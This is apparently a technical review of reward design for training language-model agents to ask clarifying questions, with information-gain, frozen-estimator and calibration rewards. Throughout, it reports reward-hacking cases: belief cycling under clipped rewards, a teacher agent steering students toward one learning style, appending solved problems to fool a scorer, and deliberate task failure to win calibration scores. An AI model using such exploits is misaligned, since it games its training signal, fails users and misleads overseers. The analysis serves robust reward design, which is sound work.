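One remedy is a fixed prior, such as the share of training users who had each intent or an even split over the list. The initial score is then the same for every conversation that starts from the same request and true intent, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. However, a fixed prior ignores the wording of the request, so if the wording already favors intent B, the first question gets credit for information that was in the request. This does no harm when training compares first questions only with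 each other, but it inflates their reward relative to later questions.

Most of this windfall disappears if another model supplies the initial belief, reading the request before the policy writes anything. This takes only one call per request, because the whole group can share the result. Part of the windfall remains if the other model reads requests less well than the policy does. A designer who already uses a separate model for the later beliefs has to add very little.

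Scoring only the final report removes the initial belief from the reward, but it also removes the guidance for individual questions. To restore that guidance, the designer can reward the initial report with its own score, S(b(0), i), and each turn with the change in score it produces. These rewards add up to the final score, so a false initial report loses at the start exactly what it gains later. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention for agents that search for documents, so that the gains along a path add up to the score at its end. For a written belief, the training should credit the initial report with its own score alone, because crediting it with the first turn's change would restore the incentive to lie.

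The problem mostly concerns written beliefs. If the set-up reads the initial belief from the policy's token probabilities before the first turn, all conversations in a group start from the same belief, so none can gain an advantage from it.

### When falls cost nothing

Designers often clip the change at zero, so that a turn is rewarded when the belief in the truth rises but not penalized when it falls. The sum then no longer telescopes. Suppose the belief in the true intent moves from 0.5 to 0.2, back to 0.5, down to 0.2 and up to 0.5 again. The unclipped changes add up to zero. With clipping, each recovery earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats, so the total reward is 1.83 nats even though the belief ends where it started.

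*ELLA* (2021) recounts a well-known precedent from reinforcement learning, in which an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle toward a goal learned to circle the goal instead, collecting reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace several such bugs to bonuses that are not differences in a potential function.

Clipping also makes unreliable questions look better than they are, so even an agent with honest beliefs can gain from it. Suppose two intents are equally likely and the answer to a vague question points to the right one 60% of the time. The agent's belief in the true intent rises to 0.6 or falls to 0.4, and its log score improves by 0.02 nats on average, which is the question's information gain. Clipping the falls to zero raises the average reward to 0.11 nats, more than five times as much.

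*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* caps the gain from any single question so that one very productive question doesn't dominate the comparison. By itself, the cap favors splitting a good question into two smaller ones, but the design also penalizes each turn.

### Belief changes as a reward in Twenty Questions

The fullest test of a clipped reward comes from Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to play Twenty Questions against a simulated user, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that knew the secret word. After each answer they read the probability b(t) that the policy itself gave to the secret word, and used the log-ratio ln[b(t)/b(t−1)]. This is the change in the log score. The reward for turn t was

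outcome + λ · max(ln[b(t)/b(t−1)], 0) + penalties

The outcome term was 2 for a correct guess. The penalties were 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one.

Two initial checks tested whether the signal was useful. In games played by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the Qwen3 models' belief in the secret word rose over the game, and it rose faster in games that ended in success. In the second check, versions of the players that had not been trained with the reward generated eight candidate questions at every turn and kept the one that raised belief the most. This improved success at every model size, although it requires knowing the answer.

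In the main experiment, all the players had the same initial fine-tuning on example games, then trained on 1,000 secret words and were tested on 433 new ones. The comparison method, StarPO, gives a whole conversation a single advantage based on its outcome.

| Success rate | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| StarPO, trajectory-level reward | 16.54% | 24.36% |
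| Reward for belief changes | 24.80% | 33.72% |

Auzina and colleagues also report 35.65% for the larger model in other tables. DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters, scored 14.35%. The advantage carried over to tasks outside the training game. In a murder mystery with five suspects, the trained agents beat StarPO by 24.5 and 28.5 percentage points. In simulated customer service, where the agent has to find out what is broken, they led by 5 and 11 points.

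The agent might have learned the habits of one simulated user, so the researchers replaced the simulator at test time. The 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 35.65% of games with the original simulator, 31.18% with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 37.64% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Without reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded in between 13% and 18% of games with all three. This is good evidence that the trained agent doesn't depend on one simulator's quirks, at least in a game where the answers are mostly matters of fact.

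Training worked best with the weight λ at 0.1, was stable at 0.05, and collapsed at 0.5 and above. The proposed explanation is that the belief term has no upper limit, while the outcome term is fixed. Raw changes in belief ranged from about −22 to 24 nats. Even at a weight of 0.1, a single rise of 24 nats adds 2.4 to the reward, more than winning the game does.

### Why clipping at zero still trained best

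Auzina and colleagues compared several ways of transforming this signal. Clipping it at zero gave the most stable training and the best results, despite the loophole. A variant that also kept only the rises, then rescaled them to a fixed range, did almost as well. Leaving the changes unclipped, so that they telescope, was noticeably worse. So was squashing them with a tanh function, which they say flattened useful differences.

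The agents showed little sign of exploiting the loophole. An agent that earned extra reward by letting its belief fall and recover would prolong its games, but the number of questions per game fell during training, and faster than under StarPO. Repeated questions also declined faster.

The turn penalty is one likely reason. At λ = 0.1, a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and back adds 0.092 to the reward, but the two turns it takes subtract 0.10, leaving a small net loss. A swing by more than a factor of 2.7 would still produce a net gain, and at λ = 0.5 the original cycle would add 0.46 for the same penalty. Auzina et al. added the penalty mainly for efficiency, but they found that it had the largest effect of all the signals they used to stabilize training.

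The credit assignment probably helps as well. Each question's tokens receive credit for the outcome and the belief change from that turn, but not for belief changes from later turns. A question that lowers the belief gets no credit for the recovery it makes possible, so training doesn't directly teach the agent to lower the belief in order to raise it again. The drawback is that a question whose value emerges only two turns later gets no credit for that value until the game is won.

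One of the rejected variants used a lagged reference policy, a copy whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's own, to try to make the reward harder to over-optimize. It did worse than clipping. The explanation is that, like the raw changes, it produced very large rewards, often negative, that could outweigh the outcome and destabilize learning. If the size of the rewards was the problem, we can learn little from the result about whether a separate model should estimate the belief.

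It also doesn't show whether clipping worked better because it removed the falls or because it removed the extreme values. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these explanations. Its agents search for documents to answer factual questions, and each search earns credit for the rise in the log-likelihood of the correct answer from that point to the end. One version clips each change in log-likelihood to between −2 and 2 before adding them up, while the other adds up the raw changes, which telescope, and clips only the resulting advantage.

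In the paper's example, three searches change the log-likelihood by +4, −3 and 0, a net gain of 1. Limiting each change before adding them up turns these into +2, −2 and 0, which sum to 0, so the credit for the productive first search disappears. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the telescoping version answered 42.6% of questions correctly, against 41.7% with the limited version and 37.8% with training on outcomes alone. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the telescoping version scored 38.2% and the limited version 38.1%.

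This evidence is modest and comes from search engines instead of users, but it suggests that a designer can control extreme values while keeping the telescoping sum. With a floor of 1% on stated probabilities, no single change can exceed 4.6 nats in either direction, and the changes still add up to the final score minus the initial score. Limiting the advantage afterwards controls the extreme values that remain. If a designer clips falls anyway, the turn penalty has to exceed the reward a cycle can produce, and conversation length is worth monitoring.

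Crediting a question with all later gains can reward an uninformative question for a good one that follows. Wang, Wang and colleagues withhold positive credit from any search that returns no new documents. The nearest equivalent for questions to users would be to withhold positive credit when the reply leaves the belief unchanged.

### Earlier and parallel designs

Rewarding each question with the change in a log score dates back to at least 2016, when *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler) trained neural networks to uncover small blocks of a hidden image. Uncovering a block counted as asking a question. The network also predicted the whole image, and the reward for each question was the log score of that prediction after the answer minus its log score before. The network learned to predict directly from the gradient of the score, and learned which questions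 to ask through reinforcement learning.

One task asked whether a statement about colored shapes was true, such as whether a blue triangle was above a yellow diamond. After 20 questions, which revealed 8% of the image, the agent was right 96% of the time, compared with 71% for random questions and 98% for a network given the whole image. On photographs of faces, the agent identified attributes such as eyeglasses or a hat with 87% accuracy after 20 questions, compared with 77% for random questions. These results support the overall design but don't show how much the difference reward contributed. Bachman et al. left that reward out in another test, on handwritten digits.

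Wang, Dai and colleagues applied the same reward to language models that search the web, in a method called IGPO. After each search, they measure the log probability that the policy gives to the correct answer, averaged over its tokens, and use the change as the reward for that turn. They don't clip negative changes, and they set the discount to 1. The final answer gets a separate reward for its overlap with the correct answer. The table gives the average overlap score on seven sets of questions.

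| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Belief changes only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Training on unclipped changes can therefore work well. IGPO rescales the changes by subtracting the group's mean change μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ, which addresses the scale problem that Auzina et al. encountered. However, n rescaled changes add up to (total gain − nμ)/σ, so the sum now depends on the number of turns. For the same total gain, each extra turn lowers the sum slightly if μ is positive, but raises it if μ is negative, which removes the protection against padding.

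Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, object to the rescaling for a different reason. The rescaling compares early searches, made with little evidence, with late ones, made with a lot, and the sums grow with the number of turns left. They rescale only among searches at the same position and divide each sum by the square root of its number of terms, which improved accuracy by a little under two points on average. They also measure the gain in probabilities instead of log probabilities. This is the linear score, which favors putting too much belief on the most likely answer, so the logarithm is safer.

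Wang, Dai and colleagues conclude that the reward for belief changes isn't subject to reward hacking, because it works even without a reward for the final answer. Their result does show that training on the signal needn't collapse, which sets it apart from rewards for confidence alone, but not that the policy earns the reward only by finding information. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that when the score depends on the full conversation, a policy can raise it by rewording its thoughts or mentioning candidate answers, even if the search has found nothing new.

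The sample games in Auzina et al. are consistent with this concern. Their agent tends to attach examples to its questions, asking whether a city is a religious center "such as Varanasi, Delhi, or Kolkata", where the StarPO agent asks only whether it is in India. A language model can more easily predict a name that has just appeared in the conversation, whether or not the user's answer supports it. The examples may simply make the questions clearer, though, and a few games aren't enough to tell.

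## Measuring the belief with a separate frozen model

When the policy supplies the belief that determines its own reward, every update to how it asks questions also changes how that belief is measured. A frozen estimator avoids this because its weights stay fixed while the policy trains.

### From conversation to reward

The designer computes the reward for a question in five steps:

1. Choose the estimator. The cheapest choice is a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, since GRPO often keeps one in memory anyway to penalize the policy for moving too far from it. A separate classifier also works.
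2. Feed the estimator the conversation up to and including the user's reply, and compute the log-likelihood of the true intent. If the dataset has correct answers but no written intents, use the correct answer.
3. Compute the same log-likelihood without the reply, and subtract it from the first.
4. Clip extreme differences.
5. Normalize the differences separately from the task reward, and credit each one to the question that produced it.

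When the user wants B, asking "Is it A?" still earns a reward of 0.69 nats, provided the estimator's probability for B rises from 0.3 to 0.6, as an honest agent's would.

"Without the reply" can mean two things. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, trains agents that read documents, and compares the likelihood after each document with the likelihood before the agent opened it. Li and colleagues keep the agent's question in both versions and delete only the user's reply. With h for the earlier conversation, the two differences are related by

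ln P(i | h, question, reply) − ln P(i | h) = [ln P(i | h, question, reply) − ln P(i | h, question)] + [ln P(i | h, question) − ln P(i | h)]

The second bracket is the effect of the question's wording alone. The policy has no access to the intent, so this effect is zero for an ideal reader. But with a language model, a question that mentions Varanasi can make Varanasi more likely before anyone has replied. Deleting only the reply keeps that effect out of the reward.

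The weakness of this version is that the policy writes the question and so influences the term that the formula subtracts, much like an agent that states its own starting belief. Suppose a confusing question lowers the estimator's probability for B from 0.3 to 0.1, and the reply then raises it to 0.6. The reward is ln 6, or 1.79 nats, instead of 0.69. A designer can guard against both problems by computing both differences and using the smaller one, which requires another pass through the estimator.

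Clipping also needs some care. Li and colleagues limit each difference to between −0.5 and 2 nats, so a large fall is penalized less than an equal rise is rewarded. If one reply lowers the probability of the true intent from 0.5 to 0.2 and the next restores it to 0.5, the two replies together receive a net reward of 0.42 nats. Their limit of three questions per conversation keeps this loophole small.

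Clipping the gains too tightly can destroy their signal. In Dou's preliminary runs, clipping at ±0.5 and normalizing the gains together with the task score left almost no variation among the gains, and only 2% of outputs were correct. Raw gains ranged from −17 to 29 nats, while the task score lay between 0 and 1, apart from a penalty of −2 for malformed output. Training became stable when Dou clipped at ±50 and normalized the two rewards separately, though Dou did not test these changes one at a time.

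Li and colleagues multiply each gain by 0.3, but normalizing the gains separately divides them by their standard deviation, which cancels that factor if the gains are the only rewards in their stream. The balance between the gains and the task reward then depends on the weight applied after normalization, which they set to 1.

### What freezing removes

An estimator with weights φ gives conversation c the reward R(c, i; φ) when the true intent is i. If φ is fixed, training can raise the average reward only by changing which conversations take place. If the policy's own weights θ supply the belief, the reward is R(c, i; θ), and training can raise it without changing the conversations.

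Freezing the estimator removes one cause of belief collapse. Suppose the policy asks "Is there anything else?" and the user says no. If this exchange does not change the estimator's probability for A at the first training step, it will not do so at the last, because training the policy does not change the estimator.

A fixed estimator also makes the reward easier to interpret. It gives the same conversation the same raw score throughout training, so a rising average means that the conversations have changed. The designer can read them to find out whether they have become more informative or better at misleading the estimator.

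Dou gives similar reasons for freezing the model: the reward doesn't drift, the results are reproducible, and GRPO already has the reference model. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use a frozen model, but to train a grader of exam answers. After each step of the grader's reasoning, they append the words that introduce the final mark and read the probability of each possible mark from a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. The reward falls when the expected mark is too far from the examiner's. They use the earlier checkpoint partly to prevent the grader from gaming the probabilities.

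Agreement with the official marks on a public benchmark rose from 0.727 to 0.794 (where 1 is perfect agreement), but supervised fine-tuning had already brought it to 0.781. Wu and colleagues also report no run with an unfrozen belief, so these results provide little evidence about whether freezing helps.

### A direct test with clarifying questions

Li and colleagues did run that comparison. Their method, CIGAsk, starts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on about 1,300 example conversations. It then trains for up to 300 GRPO steps, with five conversations per query. The main dataset, PACIFIC, has 15,087 training queries about financial tables and text, 16% of them ambiguous. The reward for a conversation is

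F1 of the final answer + 0.3 · Σ gain(t) + bonus

F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The gain for question t is the rise in the correct answer's log-likelihood under the frozen starting model. The bonus trains the policy to recognize when to ask. It is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, −0.3 for asking about a clear query or answering an ambiguous one directly, and 0 for answering a clear query directly.

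The table gives results on 1,952 validation queries. The second column of scores covers only the conversations in which the agent asked something.

| Version | F1 | F1 after asking | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, frozen scorer | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Current policy as scorer | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
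| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Fine-tuning alone gave an F1 of 0.581. Without the bonus reward, the agent rarely asked questions, and about twice as many of its questions failed, for example because it answered them itself before the user could reply. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked but benefited less from the replies. This loss was much larger in a 3-billion-parameter model, whose F1 after asking fell to nearly zero.

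The method also worked on another dataset and with another model. After retraining on a dataset of questions about text passages, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.724, against 0.638 for fine-tuning alone. On PACIFIC, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the method reached an F1 of 0.774 and asked for clarification on only 3.1% of clear queries.

The test of freezing changes only the model that computes the information gain. Replacing the frozen model with the current policy cut F1 from 0.795 to 0.607, and F1 after asking from 0.768 to 0.359. The unfrozen version did worse than using no information gain, so its score was pushing training in the wrong direction.

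That is a large effect, but it comes from a single random seed. It also doesn't look like belief collapse, because when a policy games its reward, the reward climbs while performance falls, as it did in the mathematics experiments. Here the unfrozen run's average reward rose only from 0.47 in the first 100 steps to 0.53 in the last 100, while the frozen run's rose from 0.62 to 0.78. More likely, the unfrozen reward guided training poorly. As the policy changes, so does the likelihood it gives to the correct answer with and without the reply, and the same question can earn a high reward at one step and a low one later.

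Other results suggest that scoring with the policy is unreliable but not always harmful. The rewards for belief changes in Twenty Questions and web search improved performance even though the policy supplied the belief. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three such rewards with plain GRPO in ten settings, mostly involving simulated users. The reward from Deng and colleagues did better than GRPO in five settings, InfoPO in six and IGPO in three, often by small margins. *CLEAT* did not test any of these rewards with a frozen model supplying the belief.

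Dou's experiment supports rewarding individual turns, but it doesn't show whether the scorer should be frozen. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to choose documents and answer HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. With a reward only for the final answer, F1 rose from 0.252 to 0.430 after 50 steps, then fell to zero because every output had become malformed. These outputs all received the same penalty, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. Adding the frozen model's information gain to the reward avoided this collapse and raised F1 to 0.518 after 200 steps.

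The gains averaged 4.06 nats in total for conversations with correct answers and 2.10 for those with well-formed wrong answers, though easier questions may account for some of the difference. Dou ran each version once, used groups of only two conversations, and did not compare the frozen scorer with the current policy. Small groups make the original collapse more likely, since two malformed outputs are enough to remove the whole training signal. Dou suggests that a different turn-level reward might have worked as well if it varied between conversations.

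### How a frozen classifier can still reward the wrong behavior

A designer who uses a frozen estimator still has to decide what to reward about its belief. Wan and colleagues trained a teaching agent to adapt to students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model played the student. A frozen 7-billion-parameter Gemma model read the conversation after each turn and gave a probability to each learning style.

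They added several rewards based on this classifier to a general reward for good teaching, which ignored the student's preference. Three used the probability that the classifier assigned to the true style: the rise in that probability, the rise in its logarithm, and its value at every turn. Another rewarded certainty at every turn, whichever style the classifier favored. The last rewarded any change in the belief, measured as the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one.

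Gemini 1.5 Pro compared conversations in pairs. The table shows how often each trained teacher beat a teacher trained without a reward from the classifier. The first three columns cover adaptation to the student, and the last covers general teaching quality.

| Reward from the classifier | All students | Prefer stories | Prefer hands-on | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of the true style | 75.25% | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
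| Rise in log probability of the true style | 74% | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Probability of the true style at every turn | 63% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Any movement in the belief | 74% | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Certainty at every turn | 48.25% | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

The teacher rewarded for certainty treated almost everyone as a hands-on learner. In one sample conversation, a student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and proposes experiments. The student then agrees that they learn best by doing things. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", in which the teacher tries to convince the classifier that the student is a particular type.

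The teacher had changed the conversation, not the classifier's weights, and the classifier may have interpreted that conversation reasonably. A reward for certainty is equally high whether the teacher discovers a student's preference or gets every student to express the same one. Wan and colleagues attribute the result partly to the general teaching reward, which also did not depend on the students' preferences and so gave the teacher no incentive to respect them.

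The reward for the true style's probability at every turn is the cleanest comparison for the certainty reward, since both are based on a level rather than a change. Scoring against the truth raised the win rate among students who preferred stories from 0.5% to 66.5%. It lowered the rate among hands-on students from 96% to 59.5%, as expected when a teacher stops giving everyone hands-on lessons.

The certainty-rewarded teacher almost completely failed half the students, but a designer who looked only at overall results would miss this. Across all students, the teacher adapted about as well as the baseline, and it had the best win rate for teaching quality.

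The reward for any movement in the belief did better on average than the certainty reward, even though it also doesn't depend on whether the belief is correct. But a teacher can game it by moving the belief back and forth. If the belief in one style goes from 0.9 to 0.1 and back, each change earns 1.76 nats. The teacher trained with this reward also had the lowest win rate for quality.

Rewarding the teacher at every turn for the probability of the true style made conversations longer. During training, its conversations increasingly ran past the turn limit, while those of the teacher rewarded for rises in log probability did not. This difference is expected because the rewards for rises telescope. The teacher rewarded for rises also won 81.25% of the direct comparisons of teaching quality between the two.

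The truth-scored rewards also taught the agent to ask about the student's preference. From about 10,000 training steps, the teacher rewarded when the probability of the true style rose asked about it in its first turn, while the baseline never learned to do so reliably. The evidence is limited to two types of student, played by a small model. Wan and colleagues also built a task with eight possible exercise plans, but they report results on it only for a scripted agent.

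### Why a frozen scorer failed on mathematics

In the mathematics experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the policy fooled a frozen scorer, but not an evolving one, by appending an already solved problem to its answers. This result seems to support the opposite conclusion from the experiment on clarifying questions.

The results differed because the scorers measured different things. Zhao and colleagues rewarded confidence averaged over all the tokens in the response, without using the correct answer. Easy, predictable text raises that average whether or not the policy solves the main problem. Li and colleagues rewarded the likelihood of a specific correct answer. Text about an unrelated solved problem does little to raise that likelihood, and the policy can't tailor its wording to the correct answer without knowing it.

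Freezing a confidence scorer lets the policy search a fixed target for weaknesses. A scorer that evolved with the policy may have avoided being gamed with easy text because the reward for such text changed as the policy did, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. Co-training does not reliably prevent failure either. In He and colleagues' longer tests of confidence rewards, results eventually got worse in nearly every setting. Scoring against the truth addresses the underlying problem, and freezing the scorer then keeps the measurement consistent.

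### Probability or log probability

The first reward in Wan and colleagues' table is a linear score: the rise in the probability of the true style. A linear score rewards overconfidence when an agent states its own belief, but when a frozen estimator measures the belief, the agent can change it only by changing the conversation.

If the estimator is calibrated and holds belief b, the expected linear score is

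Σ b(i) · b(i) = Σ b(i)²

In the three-intent example, Σ b(i)² is 0.38 before any question. After "Is it A?", it rises to 1 if the answer is yes and to 0.52 if the answer is no, for an average of 0.76. The expected gain is 0.38, which equals the expected improvement in the Brier score because a calibrated belief has an expected Brier score of 1 − Σ b(i)². An empty exchange leaves the belief unchanged and earns no reward.

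The linear score is therefore safe with a frozen estimator as long as the policy can't push the estimator into unjustified confidence. Suppose the policy finds wording that moves the estimator from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) without any evidence. The expected linear score rises from 0.38 to 0.495, so training reinforces the wording. The expected log score falls by 1.28 nats, so training discourages it. The log score, unlike the linear score, therefore gives some protection against the estimator's mistakes.

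Long descriptions of intent are another reason to use the logarithm. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared probability and log-probability rewards for a model's reasoning, using the policy as the scorer. Both rewards worked on mathematics problems with short answers. With long answers, the probability of the whole reference text was so small that the policy learned nothing from the probability reward, but the log-probability reward still worked.

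The arithmetic is similar for intents. If a description has 40 tokens and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole description has a probability of about 10⁻¹². A reply that raises each token's probability to 0.6 adds only about 10⁻⁹ to the linear score but 7.3 nats to the log score. The linear score doesn't have this problem for a short list of labeled intents, where the probabilities sum to one.

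### Estimator errors that the policy can exploit

A frozen estimator's mistakes are permanent, and the policy can learn to exploit them over thousands of conversations. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows how much the estimator's initial quality matters. In one comparison, agents in several simulated environments trained on a frozen model of the reward. The frozen model was sufficient in environments where it already captured the true reward, but in Absent Supervisor, where it did not, the agents' true performance collapsed.

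A weak estimator also gives too little credit for indirect replies. If a traveler says "my meeting might move", a strong estimator raises the probability that a refundable ticket matters to them, while a weak one may not. The policy then learns to prefer blunt questions whose replies are easy to interpret, even when a more natural question would reveal as much. Dou notes that the information-gain signal can be no better than the reference model's probabilities, and expects it to be noisy for long or ambiguous answers.

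The simulated user's replies also have to be accurate enough. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the user simulator with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, F1 fell only from 0.795 to 0.783, but with a 3-billion-parameter simulator it fell to 0.677. In eight conversations they checked by hand, the larger Qwen model always gave replies consistent with the true intent, while the smaller one did so only once. When the simulated user gives a wrong answer to a good question, a frozen estimator correctly lowers its probability for the true intent, and the policy receives a penalty for asking the question.

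An estimator that is calibrated on conversations from the start of training may not be calibrated on later ones, in which the policy asks different kinds of questions. A designer can check this during training because the true intents are available. In recent conversations where the estimator gives about 80% probability to the intent it ranks most likely, that intent should be correct about 80% of the time. If it is correct only 60% of the time, the rewards no longer measure what they did at the start.

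The estimator should receive as little of the policy's text as possible. It needs the questions, since a reply of "yes" is meaningless without them, but not the policy's private reasoning or its guesses about the user. Dou's formula, for example, conditions only on the original question and the documents read. Using a list of candidate intents also helps, because normalizing their probabilities to sum to one cancels the effect of any wording that makes them all more likely by the same factor.

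Using several estimators can reduce errors specific to one of them. The designer can average their log scores, or use the smallest gain so that a question is rewarded only if the reply improves every estimator's score. This helps less when the estimators have the same weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems, with a reward based on the model's own judgments of its answers. In one run, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 66% to 86%, while the share that were correct fell from 24.2% to 23.4%.

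In that run, the rate at which a judge from a different model family accepted wrong answers also rose, from 34.5% to 63.8%. A second model can thus fail in the same way as the first, although the inflation appeared in only three of five runs. A verifier that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer avoided this failure, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Limiting what an estimator reads may therefore protect it better than adding another estimator that reads the same text.

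### When to refresh the estimator

A designer who finds that the estimator has become miscalibrated can replace it and continue training. Zhao and colleagues suggest periodic updates, or a mixture of fixed and evolving scores, for larger training runs. The simplest schedule freezes the estimator during each phase of training and updates it between phases.

Updating the estimator by copying in the current policy brings the policy's distorted beliefs into the reward. Retraining it on recent conversations labeled with their true intents is safer. If the training loss is the log score, the estimator does best by learning accurate probabilities, which includes learning how little certain persuasive wordings reveal about intent. Satsangi and colleagues similarly trained the predictor in their people-tracking system on true positions.

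Labels based on an exploitable reward would make things worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* freezes its comparison model because a reward model that kept learning from the observed rewards would learn the bonus that the agent was exploiting. An estimator of intent avoids this problem as long as its labels are the users' actual intents.

Updates to the estimator should happen between conversations, and the same version should compute both scores in each difference. Suppose the old version gives the true intent a probability of 0.3 before a reply, and the new version would give it 0.5 on the same text. Subtracting the old log score from the new one would produce a reward of 0.51 nats even if the reply contained no information.

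It's less clear whether a continuously updated estimator would work better, and the test of a slowly updated copy of the policy in Twenty Questions doesn't settle this. Wu and colleagues instead measured how far their trained grader had moved from the frozen checkpoint and found only a small KL divergence. This suggests that the frozen belief still describes the policy reasonably well, though it doesn't show that the belief is accurate.

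### The case for using the policy's own belief

The main argument against freezing the estimator is that a question should help the agent that asks it. The policy acts on its own interpretation of the reply, so information that only another model can interpret may be useless to it. The policy may also learn to interpret replies that the frozen estimator can't. This is why Deng and colleagues use the policy's own likelihoods, as do Auzina and colleagues.

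Huang and colleagues develop the argument further. They define the value of asking about z, given the conversation h, as

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here Q is the expected task score if the agent asks about z, and V is its expected score if it proceeds as it normally would, which may include asking questions of its own. Both depend on the current policy, so the value of asking rises if training makes the agent better at using replies and falls if training makes it better at managing without them. An informative question can also have no value, for instance when an agent asks which airline a traveler prefers but both available flights are with the same airline.

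To estimate this value, Huang and colleagues run several continuations from the same conversation and the same hidden goal, some with the question and some without, and compare the average task scores. A small model called a controller learns to predict the difference. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, their method had the highest average score in all ten settings. Freezing the controller after its initial training lowered scores by 1.27 to 6.70 points in the six settings where they tested this.

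This is good evidence that fixed estimates of a question's usefulness go out of date, but not that a frozen measure of information does. The controller chose which questions to try during training, while the policy's reward came from the observed task scores. The controller's target also changes by definition whenever the policy changes. In contrast, how much a reply reveals about the user's intent depends only on the user, the question and the conversation so far, so the ideal value of that measure stays the same throughout training.

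A reward based on a trained model's likelihoods does not necessarily track the beliefs of the agent that acts. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, the likelihoods come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that is learning to write questions, while a separate, frozen 8-billion-parameter model carries out the task. The reward therefore changes with the question writer's beliefs, even though the agent that uses the replies stays the same.

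The two approaches can be combined by using each reward for a different purpose. A frozen estimator that reads replies at least as well as the policy can reward each question for the information it obtains. A proper score on the policy's stated belief can teach the policy to interpret replies, and the task reward can teach it which information is useful. The stated belief then affects the policy's reward for honesty but doesn't determine the reward for its questions.

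## Adding the belief score to the reward for the task

A belief score trains an agent to work out what the user wants, but the agent also has to act on what it learns, so designers add a reward for completing the task. If the scored belief is the agent's confidence in its own success, combining the two rewards can create a new way to cheat. The agent can earn a good belief score by failing on purpose, because guaranteed failure is the easiest outcome to predict.

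Suppose the agent in the three-intent example can't ask any more questions. It has to book a flight and state its confidence that the booking is what the user wanted. If it acts honestly, it books the cheapest flight, A, and states 50%. But it could instead book a flight to the wrong city, which it knows the user doesn't want, and state 0%. Its stated confidence would then be perfectly accurate, even though the booking is useless to the user.

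### When deliberate failure pays

Let p be the probability that the agent's best attempt succeeds, and c the confidence it states. If success earns 1 and the agent also receives the log score, the total is 1 + ln c after a success and ln(1 − c) after a failure. An honest agent states c = p and expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. Deliberate failure with zero confidence earns ln 1, which is 0. It therefore pays whenever p is less than H(p), which is the case for p below about 0.65.

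For a single confidence c, the Brier term is (c − y)², where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that honestly reports its probability of success p expects a penalty of p(1 − p). Subtracting two such penalties from the task reward y gives an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative for p between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting only one gives p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never negative.

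| Chance of success, p | Success plus log score | Success minus two Brier terms | Success minus one Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Deliberate failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is easy to end up with two terms by accident, because the Brier score for a full distribution adds the squared errors for every outcome. With only two outcomes, success and failure, that sum is 2(c − y)².

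Training can find the cheat quickly. With the log score and p = 0.3, an honest conversation gets a reward of −0.36 if it fails and −0.20 if it succeeds. A single conversation that gives up and states 0% gets 0, which is more than any honest conversation in its group, so GRPO reinforces it.

Asking questions helps only as much as the answers reduce the agent's uncertainty. If the agent asks "Is it A?" and the user says yes, it books A and earns 1. If the user says no, its best guess is B, with p = 0.6. Under the log score, it then scores higher by failing on purpose than by booking B, so every user who wanted B or C gets a useless booking.

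### RLCR: success minus one Brier term

In July 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed the version with one Brier term, calling it RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is

y − (c − y)²

The shorter belief format described earlier uses the same formula.

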